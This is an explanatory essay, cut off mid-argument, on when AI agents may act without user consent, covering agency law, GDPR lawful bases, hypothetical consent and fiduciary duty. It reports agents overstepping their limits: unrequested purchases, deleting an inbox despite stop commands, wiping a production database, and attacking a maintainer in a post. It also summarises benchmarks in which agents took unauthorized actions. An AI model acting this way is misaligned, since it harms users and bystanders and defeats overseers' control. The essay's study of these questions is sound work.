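# When an AI Agent May Act Without the User's Consent: Fiduciary Duty, Contract, Public Mandate and Emergency Authority

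## What it means for an AI agent's action to be authorized

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, paying bills, placing orders or deleting files, whereas a chatbot only produces text. The user's consent is usually taken to authorize these actions, but users cannot foresee every task, they cannot always be asked, and many of the people an agent deals with never agreed to anything. Law and ethics provide other grounds for acting: the duties that come with a position of trust, a contract, a task laid down by law, an emergency, and a weighing of one party's interests against another's.

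An invented case helps to keep these apart. Joan is 81 and lives alone. She subscribes to an assistant agent and has connected it to her email, her bank account, her shopping accounts and the motion sensors in her home. Joan is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts and from whom it takes instructions. The company that puts the agent into use and answers for it is the deployer. Over a few months six situations come up:

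- An electricity bill is about to fall overdue. Joan has not approved the payment, and the agent could make it.
- Joan orders a transfer of $9,000 to a man she has met only online. Her emails with him look like a romance scam.
- She asks for a new kettle. The cheapest is on a retail site whose terms forbid AI agents.
- Bank records suggest that a relative is draining her savings. The agent could report this to the public office that protects vulnerable adults.
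- The sensors register a fall at 3 a.m. and Joan does not respond. The agent could call an ambulance.
- To be of any use with her mail, the agent reads messages in which Joan's friends write about their own illnesses and quarrels.

### Ability, permission and liability

Joan's passwords and payment details give the agent the technical ability to do all six things, but they don't determine whether it has permission to do them or who is liable for the result.

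*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) discusses a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. The bot was able to make the purchase, but whether it had permission is harder to judge. Someone who asks for eggs presumably wants a good price, but just after an outbreak of bird flu a high price may be the going rate, and going without a staple has drawbacks too. Engineers can limit what an agent is able to do, and doing so is often wise. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that the programming interfaces between software and online shops may constrain an AI agent more firmly than the threat of a lawsuit constrains a human one. A spending cap of $50 would protect Joan from losing $9,000, but it would not by itself authorize the agent to spend any amount below the cap.

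A company can also be liable for something its agent did without permission. In a Canadian case that Desai and Riedl describe, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could get a discount that the airline did not offer. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", but a civil tribunal rejected the argument and held it responsible for a promise it had never approved. Conversely, if Joan's bank reverses a mistaken charge, there may be no financial loss, but she can still object that the agent spent her money without asking.

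### Whose permission is missing

A license is whatever makes an action permissible that would otherwise wrong someone. Consent is the familiar example, since a surgeon's cut would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it. A license has to hold against the particular person who would otherwise be wronged. Joan's agreement that the agent may read her inbox removes any complaint she might have, but not any complaint from the friend who wrote to her about a biopsy. The friend is an affected person, someone whose interests an action touches whether or not she uses the agent. One therefore has to identify whose permission is missing before asking which ground might apply.

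Paying the electricity bill requires Joan's permission, which the agent lacks, because the money is hers. The agent also lacks her permission to call an ambulance. The call discloses her state of health and brings strangers into her home, and she is in no condition to agree. A report to the adult-protection office would disclose her private affairs without her agreement and expose a relative to an accusation that may be false.

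The transfer is a special case because Joan has told the AI agent to make it. She has not permitted the agent to refuse, delay or phone her daughter. A human agent has a duty to comply with all lawful instructions from the principal, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often draw on. The AI agent therefore needs authority to withhold the money just as much as it would to spend it.

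In the kettle example, Joan has agreed but the owner of the retail site has not. American courts have treated these as two separate permissions. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* recounts an earlier dispute in which Facebook had revoked the access of a rival service, Power Ventures, and the court held that the service needed authorization from both Facebook and its users. A district court took the same view in March 2026, in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity. The law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarizes the decision as finding that an agent that enters accounts on a site that prohibits it may break the law even with the user's permission. An appeals court has since vacated the district court's injunction, but it did not hold that a user's permission can substitute for a platform's.

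The number of people an agent affects is easy to underestimate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect, much more than on how it was built. The paper says providers should begin by listing every action, data flow, connected system and affected person. For Joan's agent, that list would include everyone who writes to her.

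### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has the most developed vocabulary for what an instruction permits. The American Law Institute defines agency as a fiduciary relationship. A fiduciary holds discretionary power over another person's interests and must use it loyally and carefully for that person. Both sides must agree to the relationship, and the principal, the person the agent acts for, keeps control.

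An agent has **actual authority** when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act. If Joan asks a neighbor to take $180 from Joan's purse and pay the plumber, the neighbor has actual authority to do so.

**Implied authority** is the part of actual authority that the principal did not spell out. It covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. For example, Open Casebook's teaching text *Agency* (2025) says that a driver told to take a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, although nobody mentioned it. Desai and Riedl give a less clear case. At 3 p.m. an employer tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask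 anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. They think the assistant probably had the authority to choose the expensive service, given the urgency and the lack of direction. If the employer had set a limit of $100, the answer would change, and a human agent who exceeded it would owe the difference.

Implied authority covers far less than everything that might be convenient. Open Casebook cites a 2018 decision in which an attorney, hired by a client for tax and estate planning, signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. The court held that he lacked the authority to sign it. An AI agent that fills in forms for an 81-year-old will regularly encounter similar agreements.

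Whether the agent may pay the electricity bill thus depends on what Joan told it. An instruction to "look after the household accounts" very likely covers the payment, but "sort my mail" does not. Under the Restatement, actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. It also ends if the principal loses the mental capacity to do the act herself, once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her incapable, though a written instrument can preserve the authority. These rules assume somebody who can notice that Joan is declining, and it is far from clear what would count as notice to software that reads her email every day.

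**Apparent authority** exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. Riedl and Desai give the example of an employee with the title and business card of a VP of Operations. A supplier may rely on these and hold the company to a large contract, even if the company had privately forbidden the employee to sign one.

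An agent has apparent authority only if the third party's belief that it is authorized can be traced to the principal. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency* states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent. Under that rule, a bar manager would not gain apparent authority just by telling a distributor that she is authorized to buy for the bar, contrary to an example in Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*. The bar must have done something itself, such as putting her in charge of the menu. Similarly, a message to a retailer from Joan's agent saying that it may buy on her behalf is not evidence of apparent authority, but a payment card that Joan herself saved to the account might be.

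Apparent authority can bind Joan to the retailer, but it does not make the purchase permissible toward her, because an agent has a duty to stay within its *actual* authority. Apparent authority is best understood as a rule about liability. Ratification, in which the principal approves an act afterwards, also determines who is bound and does not show that the agent had permission when it acted.

### Why the authority belongs to people and organizations

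An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because only a person can be a principal or an agent. As Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the Restatement counts as persons only individuals, organizations, governmental bodies and other entities with the capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A comment in the Restatement classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell points out that the comment is qualified by "at present" and seems to be about simple automated programs, and he argues that the law should recognize autonomous systems as persons.

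In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes a similar position in Europe, where an AI agent has no legal personality and can bind its user only within the authority the user gave it. Under this position, claims over the agent's mistakes are brought against the people and companies behind it.

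There are two practical reasons for this besides legal tradition. First, agency begins with an agreement between two parties, and Desai and Riedl maintain that software cannot enter into one. Second, agency law relies on deterrence. A human agent who exceeds his authority may lose his pay, become liable for the deal or owe punitive damages, but these penalties do not deter a program. More capable systems weaken Powell's opponents' argument about autonomy, but greater capability does not make a system a party that can be sued.

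Calling an AI agent's action authorized therefore means that some person or organization had a license for it. Which one can matter a good deal. If the agent is only Joan's tool, Joan is the one acting, and the deployer may owe her little beyond what its terms of service promise. Stern and Greenwood describe another possibility, in which the company that operates the system is Joan's legal agent and owes her a fiduciary's loyalty. To decide which applies, a court would look at how she set up the system and what terms she accepted, among other things.

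### The six lawful bases in European data protection

Agency law deals mainly with the principal's permission. Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful for questions about the friends whose messages the agent reads. It permits an organization to process personal data only on at least one of six lawful bases. The table follows *Process personal data lawfully*, guidance from the board of European data-protection regulators (EDPB), and the wording in GDPR.eu's *Art. 6 GDPR Lawfulness of processing*.

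| Lawful basis | When it permits processing | Corresponding ground |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person has agreed to it for one or more specific purposes | Consent |
| Contract | It is necessary for a contract with the person, or for steps she requests beforehand | Contract |
| Legal obligation | It is necessary to comply with a law that binds the organization | Public mandate |
| Vital interests | It is necessary to protect the vital interests of the person or of someone else | Emergency authority |
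| Public task | It is necessary for a task in the public interest that the law provides for | Public mandate |
| Legitimate interests | The organization has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not override | Legitimate interests |

Consent is one of six entries and has no formal priority over the others. Some of Joan's cases fit the table well. The ambulance call seems to fall under vital interests, and a report to the adult-protection office could fall under legal obligation if a statute required the deployer to make it. The friends have neither consented nor signed a contract with the deployer, so legitimate interests is the most likely basis for their messages.

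That last basis, legitimate interests, may soon have clearer legal support. On 21 October 2026, the EU member states agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification. According to the German news site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the text would let organizations rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop *or operate* an AI system. Many providers already do so for training, though this use has been legally contested. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027.

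However, the list only partly fits AI agents, because Article 6 governs the processing of personal data and agents do much else. It may entitle the deployer to read the electricity bill, but it cannot entitle anyone to pay it with Joan's money. It also does not resolve the retailer's objection to AI agents, which is unrelated to Joan's privacy. Nannini and colleagues count the GDPR as one of many EU laws that an agent's actions can trigger, along with the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and product liability rules.

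Fiduciary duty is also not one of the six lawful bases. Agency law makes loyalty part of the definition of acting for someone else, but a deployer cannot cite loyalty to Joan as its lawful basis for processing data. It would have to justify the same conduct on the basis of contract, consent or legitimate interests.

### Points of dispute

Most people would want the agent to call the ambulance, but they disagree about what this implies for the other cases. One dispute is about safeguards. Suppose the deployer caps the agent's spending, keeps a log, promptly tells Joan what the agent has done and can reverse every payment. Some would say these measures make her agreement unnecessary for small matters, while others would say they only limit the damage from acting without it.

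People also disagree about whether the label matters. A deployer could write into its terms that every user consents to emergency calls, reports and fraud checks, and then describe each of the six actions as something Joan agreed to. That would mislead Joan, even if the action was right and the wording seems harmless. Consent is something she can refuse or withdraw, so a deployer that would have acted regardless is telling her she has a choice when she has none.

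Someone must then decide whether an exception applies. That could be the deployer when it writes the rules, a regulator, a court, or a relative whom Joan named in advance. In practice, it could be the software itself, for example when it has a sensor reading at 3 a.m. and no one has replied.

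## The case for relying on the user's consent

If only consent can authorize an agent, nobody has to judge on Joan's behalf whether an exception applies. She decides what happens to her money, mail and front door, and the agent does what she has agreed to. Every other ground lets someone else decide that her agreement is unnecessary, often the company that deployed the agent and earns money from its use.

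This rests on the idea that some decisions belong to a person whether or not she makes them well. The philosopher David Enoch (2017) gives an example in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. His daughter, worried about his health, holds on to the salt at dinner. If he knows the risk and still asks for it, she offends against his autonomy by refusing, even though nothing important in his life depends on the salt. By the same reasoning, Joan may buy an overpriced kettle if she wants one. In a later article, Enoch argues that consent matters because autonomy is valuable, and that a person's life is more autonomous the more control she has over it.

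Consent also has practical advantages. An instruction such as "pay any household bill up to $200" specifies a maximum amount, a kind of payee and a kind of act, so software can check a proposed payment against all three. An instruction to act in Joan's best interests is much harder to check, because the agent would first have to work out what is good for her. Joan can also lower the limit or disconnect her bank account at any time, without giving a reason.

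### Consent as authorization and as waiver

The most detailed account of what a person does when she consents comes from medical ethics. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) defines informed consent as an autonomous authorization. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, substantially understands what she is authorizing, and is substantially free of control by others.

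To authorize an act is to use whatever right or power one has to give another person the right to act. This is more than going along with a proposal. A patient who submits to a doctor's order has assented without using any authority of his own, and Faden and Beauchamp compare him to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. A person who authorizes an act also takes on some responsibility for the result, and has to understand that she is doing so. If Joan authorizes payments up to $200 and the agent carefully pays a $180 bill, she shares responsibility for the payment even if she later regrets it.

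An authorization can be narrow or broad. A patient may agree to a single procedure or authorize her doctor to make all her medical decisions. Consent therefore doesn't require the user to approve each of the agent's actions separately.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a communication by which a person waives particular obligations, prohibitions or rights in a controlled way. For example, there is a standing prohibition on reading other people's mail. When Joan lets the agent read her mail for appointments, she waives that prohibition for that purpose, but the prohibition on forwarding her mail to strangers stays in force. This account suits AI agents well because it implies that the ordinary prohibitions still apply wherever Joan has said nothing.

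Manson and O'Neill also argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. A list of everything an agent might do with an inbox would be many pages long, and Joan would be less likely to understand it than a short description.

Faden and Beauchamp separate real authorization from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. They imagine Carol, a well-informed 19-year-old who agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the age of consent for surgery is 21. Carol has authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. A patient can also sign a form that satisfies every rule without authorizing anything. Some health professionals call getting a signature "consenting the patient." The moral case for consent depends on real authorization, which people rarely give by accepting fine print.

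In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer (2011) challenge the demanding standard of autonomous authorization as the test of valid consent in clinical research. They propose a test based on whether the transaction is fair. This test would be easier for software companies to meet, since few users understand in any depth what an agent does. But it would also weaken the claim that Joan's consent puts her in control, because a person can get a fair deal without knowing much about it.

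### The conditions of valid consent

Bioethicists generally call consent valid if the person giving it has sufficient capacity, has enough information and acts voluntarily, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The GDPR turns similar ideas into legal conditions for processing personal data:

- **Freely given.** Joan must have a real choice. It counts against the deployer if it makes the service conditional on her agreeing to data processing that the service does not need.
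- **Specific.** She agrees to particular purposes, and agreement to one does not extend to others.
- **Informed.** She knows at least who will process her data and why.
- **Unambiguous.** She makes a statement or takes some clear affirmative step. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count.
- **Withdrawable.** She can withdraw at any time, as easily as she agreed. Processing that took place before then remains lawful.

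The organization also has to be able to prove that the user consented. These conditions cover only data, but they reasonably describe what consent to an agent's other actions, such as purchases or phone calls, would require.

Two of them are difficult for agents to meet. People buy a general assistant so they don't have to specify every purpose, and Joan cannot agree in March to a specific use of her mail that nobody will think of until June. Narrow consent would leave the agent unable to help, while consent to "managing my email" may be too vague to count as specific.

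Withdrawing consent is difficult because agents act quickly and their actions have lasting effects. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 documented incidents with deployed AI systems, including some ordinary chatbots. They include three cases in which someone had the right to refuse, but it was too late to do so or refusing had no effect. An agent built on the software OpenClaw began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. A coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

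### Extending consent to unforeseen actions

Defenders of consent have several ways to extend it to actions the user never specifically approved. The most modest is implied authority, which still rests on something the user said.

Another is a standing permission, such as "always pay the electricity company". This is actual consent given in advance, and in Faden and Beauchamp's terms a broad authorization. It works well as long as circumstances resemble those Joan had in mind. If a faulty meter produces a bill for $4,000, the wording of her permission covers the payment, but it is doubtful that she meant to authorize it.

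The most ambitious extension is hypothetical consent, the claim that an action is permissible because the person *would* have agreed if asked. It could apply to almost anything an agent does, so it matters a good deal whether it is consent at all.

Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973) contains the classic objection to hypothetical consent. John Rawls had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing in the hand, and adds that the other would have agreed to this rule before the game. In Dworkin's view, the argument for throwing in the hand is that it is fair, and the imaginary agreement adds nothing to that argument.

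Dworkin also shows how hypothetical consent can mislead. In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair to force him to sell it for that price on Wednesday just because he would have accepted on Monday. An agent that predicts Joan's wishes from her past behavior could easily make this mistake.

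He allows an exception. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would agree to a transfusion if he were awake. If he would, his will already favors the decision when the doctor makes it, and he loses nothing by not being consulted.

Enoch considers two objections in trying to explain why the exception works. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless someone exercises it. On this view, hypothetical consent is no more use than hypothetical water is to a thirsty person. The second is that hypothetical consent is redundant. A patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, and that wish seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

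Enoch answers the second objection by saying that a patient might agree for many different reasons, such as fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor only needs to know that she would agree, not why. He then compares two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from a transfusion, one of whom is a Christian Scientist who would refuse it on religious grounds. There is surely some moral difference between treating her and treating the other patient, and the natural way to describe it is that only one of them would have consented.

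Enoch answers the first objection by arguing that consent protects both nonalienation, his term for living in line with one's deep commitments, and sovereignty, or having the final say. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect nonalienation, because a doctor can respect a patient's commitments while she is unconscious, but it cannot protect sovereignty. For example, once Enoch has asked for the salt, it doesn't matter what he would have asked for under other conditions.

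This gives fairly clear answers in two of Joan's cases. After her fall, she is unconscious and has made no decision for the ambulance call to override, so what she would want matters a great deal. If she had firmly told her family that she never wanted to go back to a hospital, that would count against the call. The electricity bill is different because the agent can message her and wait for an answer. If it pays without asking because it assumes she would agree, it takes away her final say when she could have used it.

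The suspected romance scam is harder. Enoch discusses a similar case: a man is about to step onto an unstable bridge, and there is no time to explain the danger, perhaps because he speaks another language. Physically restraining him may be permissible, since he would agree if he knew. Joan may also not know that the man she met online is a fraud, but the agent can warn her. Her hypothetical consent gives some support for briefly delaying the payment while it does so. If she understands the warning and still wants to send the $9,000, the agent can no longer rely on what a better-informed Joan would choose, and a refusal would need some other justification.

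Hypothetical consent is therefore of limited use to deployers. It counts only when the person cannot be reached in time and there is good evidence about her own commitments, not just the average user's. In other cases Dworkin's objection holds, and anyone who says "she would have agreed" should state what reason they think she would have had for agreeing.

### How often agents go beyond what users authorized

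Consent can limit an agent only if the agent stays within it, and users often report that agents do not. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 6,623 instances of an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user did not expect. They sorted these into 23 categories. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the instances, did work outside the task in 7.5% and took consequential steps without asking in 4.2%. In 1.2%, users complained that the agent had asked for permission unnecessarily.

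These figures don't measure how common such failures are, because people post about what annoys them. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. That is a problem for consent, because Joan can't object to a failure she hasn't noticed.

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. In 261 of the incidents, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one of these, which Riedl and Desai discuss, OpenAI's Operator agent made a $31 egg purchase for a journalist who had only asked it to *find* cheap eggs.

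A controlled test gives a better idea of how agents behave when nothing stops them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in areas such as finance, travel and health care. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions the user has not authorized. In one task, a programmer asks the agent to diagnose an error and consult a forum, but has not authorized it to post there under the programmer's name.

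The agents worked in a simulated environment where they could always complete the task properly, but no technical barrier prevented the unauthorized action. Each task also contained some pressure to overstep, such as a vague or outdated instruction or a tempting shortcut. Another language model played the user and replied only when the agent contacted it. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort, using three software frameworks that connect models to tools, for 6,864 runs in total.

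Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. Completing the task was no sign of good behavior, because 19.1% of the completed runs also contained an unauthorized action. The main comparisons were as follows:

| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|
| The action would cause direct harm / would not | 17.9% / 20.8% |
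| Ordinary pressure / malicious instructions planted in the material | 23.5% / 17.6% |
| Low / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

Agents overstepped about as often when the action was harmless, with no money, data or privacy at stake, as when it was harmful, and the difference was not statistically significant. A safety test that looks only for damage would miss the harmless cases. Ordinary pressure led to more overstepping than deliberate attacks did, so protecting agents against such attacks would not solve the problem either.

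The last row suggests that agents should ask more often, but it shows only an association. Agents chose when to ask, and those that asked may have been more cautious in general or had tasks with clearer boundaries. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, effort and subject area. However, their simulated user knew exactly where the boundary lay and refused every proposal to cross it. Real users are sometimes busy, undecided or easily persuaded, and Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed before anyone concludes that asking causes the lower rate.

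The benchmark is discouraging evidence about consent as a control, because even recent models that complete about 95% of their tasks do not always stay within the user's instructions. The everyday rate may well be lower than one in five, since these tasks were designed to tempt the agent. Checking whether an agent stayed within its instructions is also harder than the $200 limit suggests. In one task, a user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent her performance dates, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer judged that this exceeded the instruction, but the AI system that scored the runs judged that it did not.

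Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent should stay within its authorization and measure how often it fails to, so their benchmark can't show whether consent is a good moral ground. Frequent violations of a rule don't show that the rule is mistaken.

### Whether users' approvals stop overreach

AuthorizationBench tests the agent's side of the arrangement. The user's side may be no more reliable, as Yan found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026). In the experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

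Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. In the third, participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

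The standing rules gave the worst protection, even though people write them calmly and in advance. Participants with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% under case-by-case approval and 54% under automated review. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points, respectively. Only the gap with case-by-case approval remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

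The rules had little effect because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when they were asked later, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, a human had approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically. "Never" would have been the better choice for private information, since every action involving it that day was overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known this when they wrote the rules, and it was reasonable to leave the decision for later.

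It is less clear why people with standing rules, when asked, approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% under case-by-case approval. Writing the rules may have made them less vigilant, but Yan's design cannot establish this, because they saw only the actions that their own "ask" rules had referred to them. The experiment also involved no real money or mail. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, though excluding them gave similar results.

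Adding an approval step does not necessarily stop unwanted actions. Users also cannot easily tell how well they are protected, since participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

It is less clear what the results imply for consent as a moral ground. Yan counts an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not require it. But people can want things they did not originally ask for, and a participant who is asked whether to buy $12 travel insurance and says yes has agreed to buy it. On the face of it, then, the 133 approved actions had the user's consent. Whether the participants really authorized them depends on how well they understood each request and how much thought they gave it. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule referred an overreach action to a participant who had said before the experiment that an agent should never do it. Participants approved 24 of those actions, which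 gives reason to doubt that approval always meant authorization. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have approved without much thought.

### Third parties and people who cannot consent

Better instructions and approval screens could fix many of these failures, but not those where the user is the wrong person to ask. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, Joan can pass on only rights she already has. She has no right to decide who learns about her friend's biopsy or to open a retailer's site to AI agents, so she cannot give her agent those rights, however carefully she words her consent.

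Wang and colleagues describe incidents in which agents harmed people who had never used them. Amazon's agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. In another case, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected code because an AI agent had written it. The agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The volunteer would have had the same complaint even if the agent's user had approved every word of the post.

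An agent can sometimes ask third parties for their consent too, for example before recording a phone call. But Joan's agent would have to contact everyone who has ever written to her, and would need to read the messages to find out who else is mentioned. Joan's friends expect her to read their letters, but it doesn't follow that by writing to her they have agreed to let a company's software analyze those letters.

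Other people cannot consent at all, at least for a time. Joan cannot while she is unconscious, and neither can a small child or someone with advanced dementia. Faden and Beauchamp describe competence as a gatekeeper that identifies whose consent it is appropriate to seek. The legal test errs in both directions, and they point out that some people whom the law treats as incompetent can give informed consent, as Carol did. Neither Joan's age nor a foolish decision about a man she met online is evidence of incapacity.

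People can consent in advance to decisions made when they are no longer able to consent. While she is well, Joan can tell the agent when to call an ambulance, or sign a power of attorney that lets her daughter decide for her later. But an agent acting for someone who lost capacity without making such arrangements, or for a child who has never had capacity, needs a ground other than that person's consent.

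## The case for fiduciary duty

Human fiduciaries routinely make decisions for other people without asking them first. A trustee sells shares and buys bonds for children who may never hear about it. A guardian agrees to dental treatment for a man with advanced dementia. A company's directors borrow money without polling the shareholders, and a daughter with power of attorney pays her mother's care home. If a loyal person may act this way, perhaps a loyal AI agent may too, without the user approving each step.

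### Where a fiduciary's power comes from

Being trustworthy does not by itself give any of these people the power to decide. The legal scholar Paul Miller says in *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* (2013) that this power ordinarily comes from the consent of the person whose affairs are at stake. The daughter can pay the care home because her mother signed a power of attorney appointing her. Trustees get their power from whoever set up the trust, and directors get theirs from the company's articles and from statute. The law gives parents authority over their children, and courts appoint guardians for adults who cannot decide for themselves. In rare cases, a person acquires authority just by undertaking to act. Miller's example is a doctor who gives emergency treatment to an incapable adult when nobody else can decide for the patient.

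A fiduciary's power is always limited. A trustee may manage the trust's property but cannot sign a contract that personally binds the beneficiaries, and a parent's authority ends when the child comes of age.

### The duties that go with the power

An agent's duties under American common law are typical. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, and Desai and Riedl describe them in similar terms:

- **Loyalty.** The agent acts only for the principal's benefit. She may not take a secret profit, help the other side of a deal, compete with the principal or use his confidences for her own purposes. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000 and pockets the difference.
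- **Care.** The agent works with the competence and diligence that are normal for such agents, and uses any special skill she has.
- **Obedience.** She follows lawful instructions and stays within her actual authority.
- **Candor.** She makes a reasonable effort to tell the principal what he would want to know, including any breach of her own duties.

Conventional theory treats care and loyalty as the fundamental fiduciary duties, but *Rediscovering the Duty of Obedience* argues that both rest on obedience. If so, an agent that blocks Joan's suspicious transfer for her own good has failed in its most basic duty.

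### The argument for a loyal AI agent

Instructions are always incomplete. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, the customers or the marketing methods. A longer instruction would still leave gaps, and an agent that asked about every choice would save the user little work. Some principals leave gaps on purpose because they expect the agent to know more than they do when the choice arises.

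A duty of loyalty gives the agent a standard for filling these gaps. As Kolt explains, a principal does not have to list prohibitions with each instruction, because the agent must interpret the instruction in the principal's interest. If Joan says "look after the household accounts", a loyal agent could switch her to a cheaper electricity tariff, but not to a more expensive one that pays the deployer a commission, although she mentioned neither. Yan's experiment on permission rules strengthens the argument, since participants often approved overreach when the agent asked them about it, and a duty of loyalty would protect users even when they aren't paying attention.

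Nothing guarantees that current agents are loyal in this sense. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it for $450 elsewhere because the deployer has a deal with that seller. The user stays within her budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. Deployers can arrange this through the system prompt, a set of instructions they add to the user's request, usually without the user seeing it. In February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked such instructions above the user's.

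The deployer's motive doesn't have to be greedy. In another of their examples, an agent trained to care about animals buys a phonograph from the more expensive of two sellers because that seller campaigns against animal cruelty. A human agent who did this would also breach the duty of loyalty by spending the principal's money on the agent's own values.

The idea of imposing such duties on technology companies predates AI agents. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. Balkin (2014) pointed out on the blog Balkinization that a company that is merely a stranger to its users may use their data against them unless its terms of service forbid this, and it can often change the terms. A fiduciary would have a duty not to use the data against them even if it had promised nothing.

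*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, extends the idea to the developers and deployers of AI agents and proposes four obligations. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users toward their own products in ways that materially harm those users. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

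The brief argues that disclosure alone is inadequate, because a user cannot see the options the agent passed over. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that courts would impose fiduciary duties without new legislation, since agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly. They want Congress to follow a 1974 pensions statute, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions.

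Even these advocates of loyalty concede that an agent needs the user's consent where mistakes are severe and hard to reverse, and the duty they propose covers only what the user has delegated.

### A duty limits a power but does not create one

Suppose a neighbor finds Joan's bank card, uses it to pay her electricity bill on time, takes no reward, and tells her exactly what he did. He has been loyal, careful and candid, but he had no right to use her card. The central objection to fiduciary duty as a ground for acting without consent is that promising to use a power well does not give someone that power.

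Miller's theory explains why. He regards a fiduciary's power as a form of authority or, in the vocabulary used here, a license. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People pursue their purposes through legal capacities, such as the capacity to make contracts or to manage property.
2. A fiduciary exercises a capacity that comes from the beneficiary, or from someone who has devoted it to her benefit.
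3. The capacity therefore remains her means of pursuing her own ends, even while the fiduciary is exercising it.
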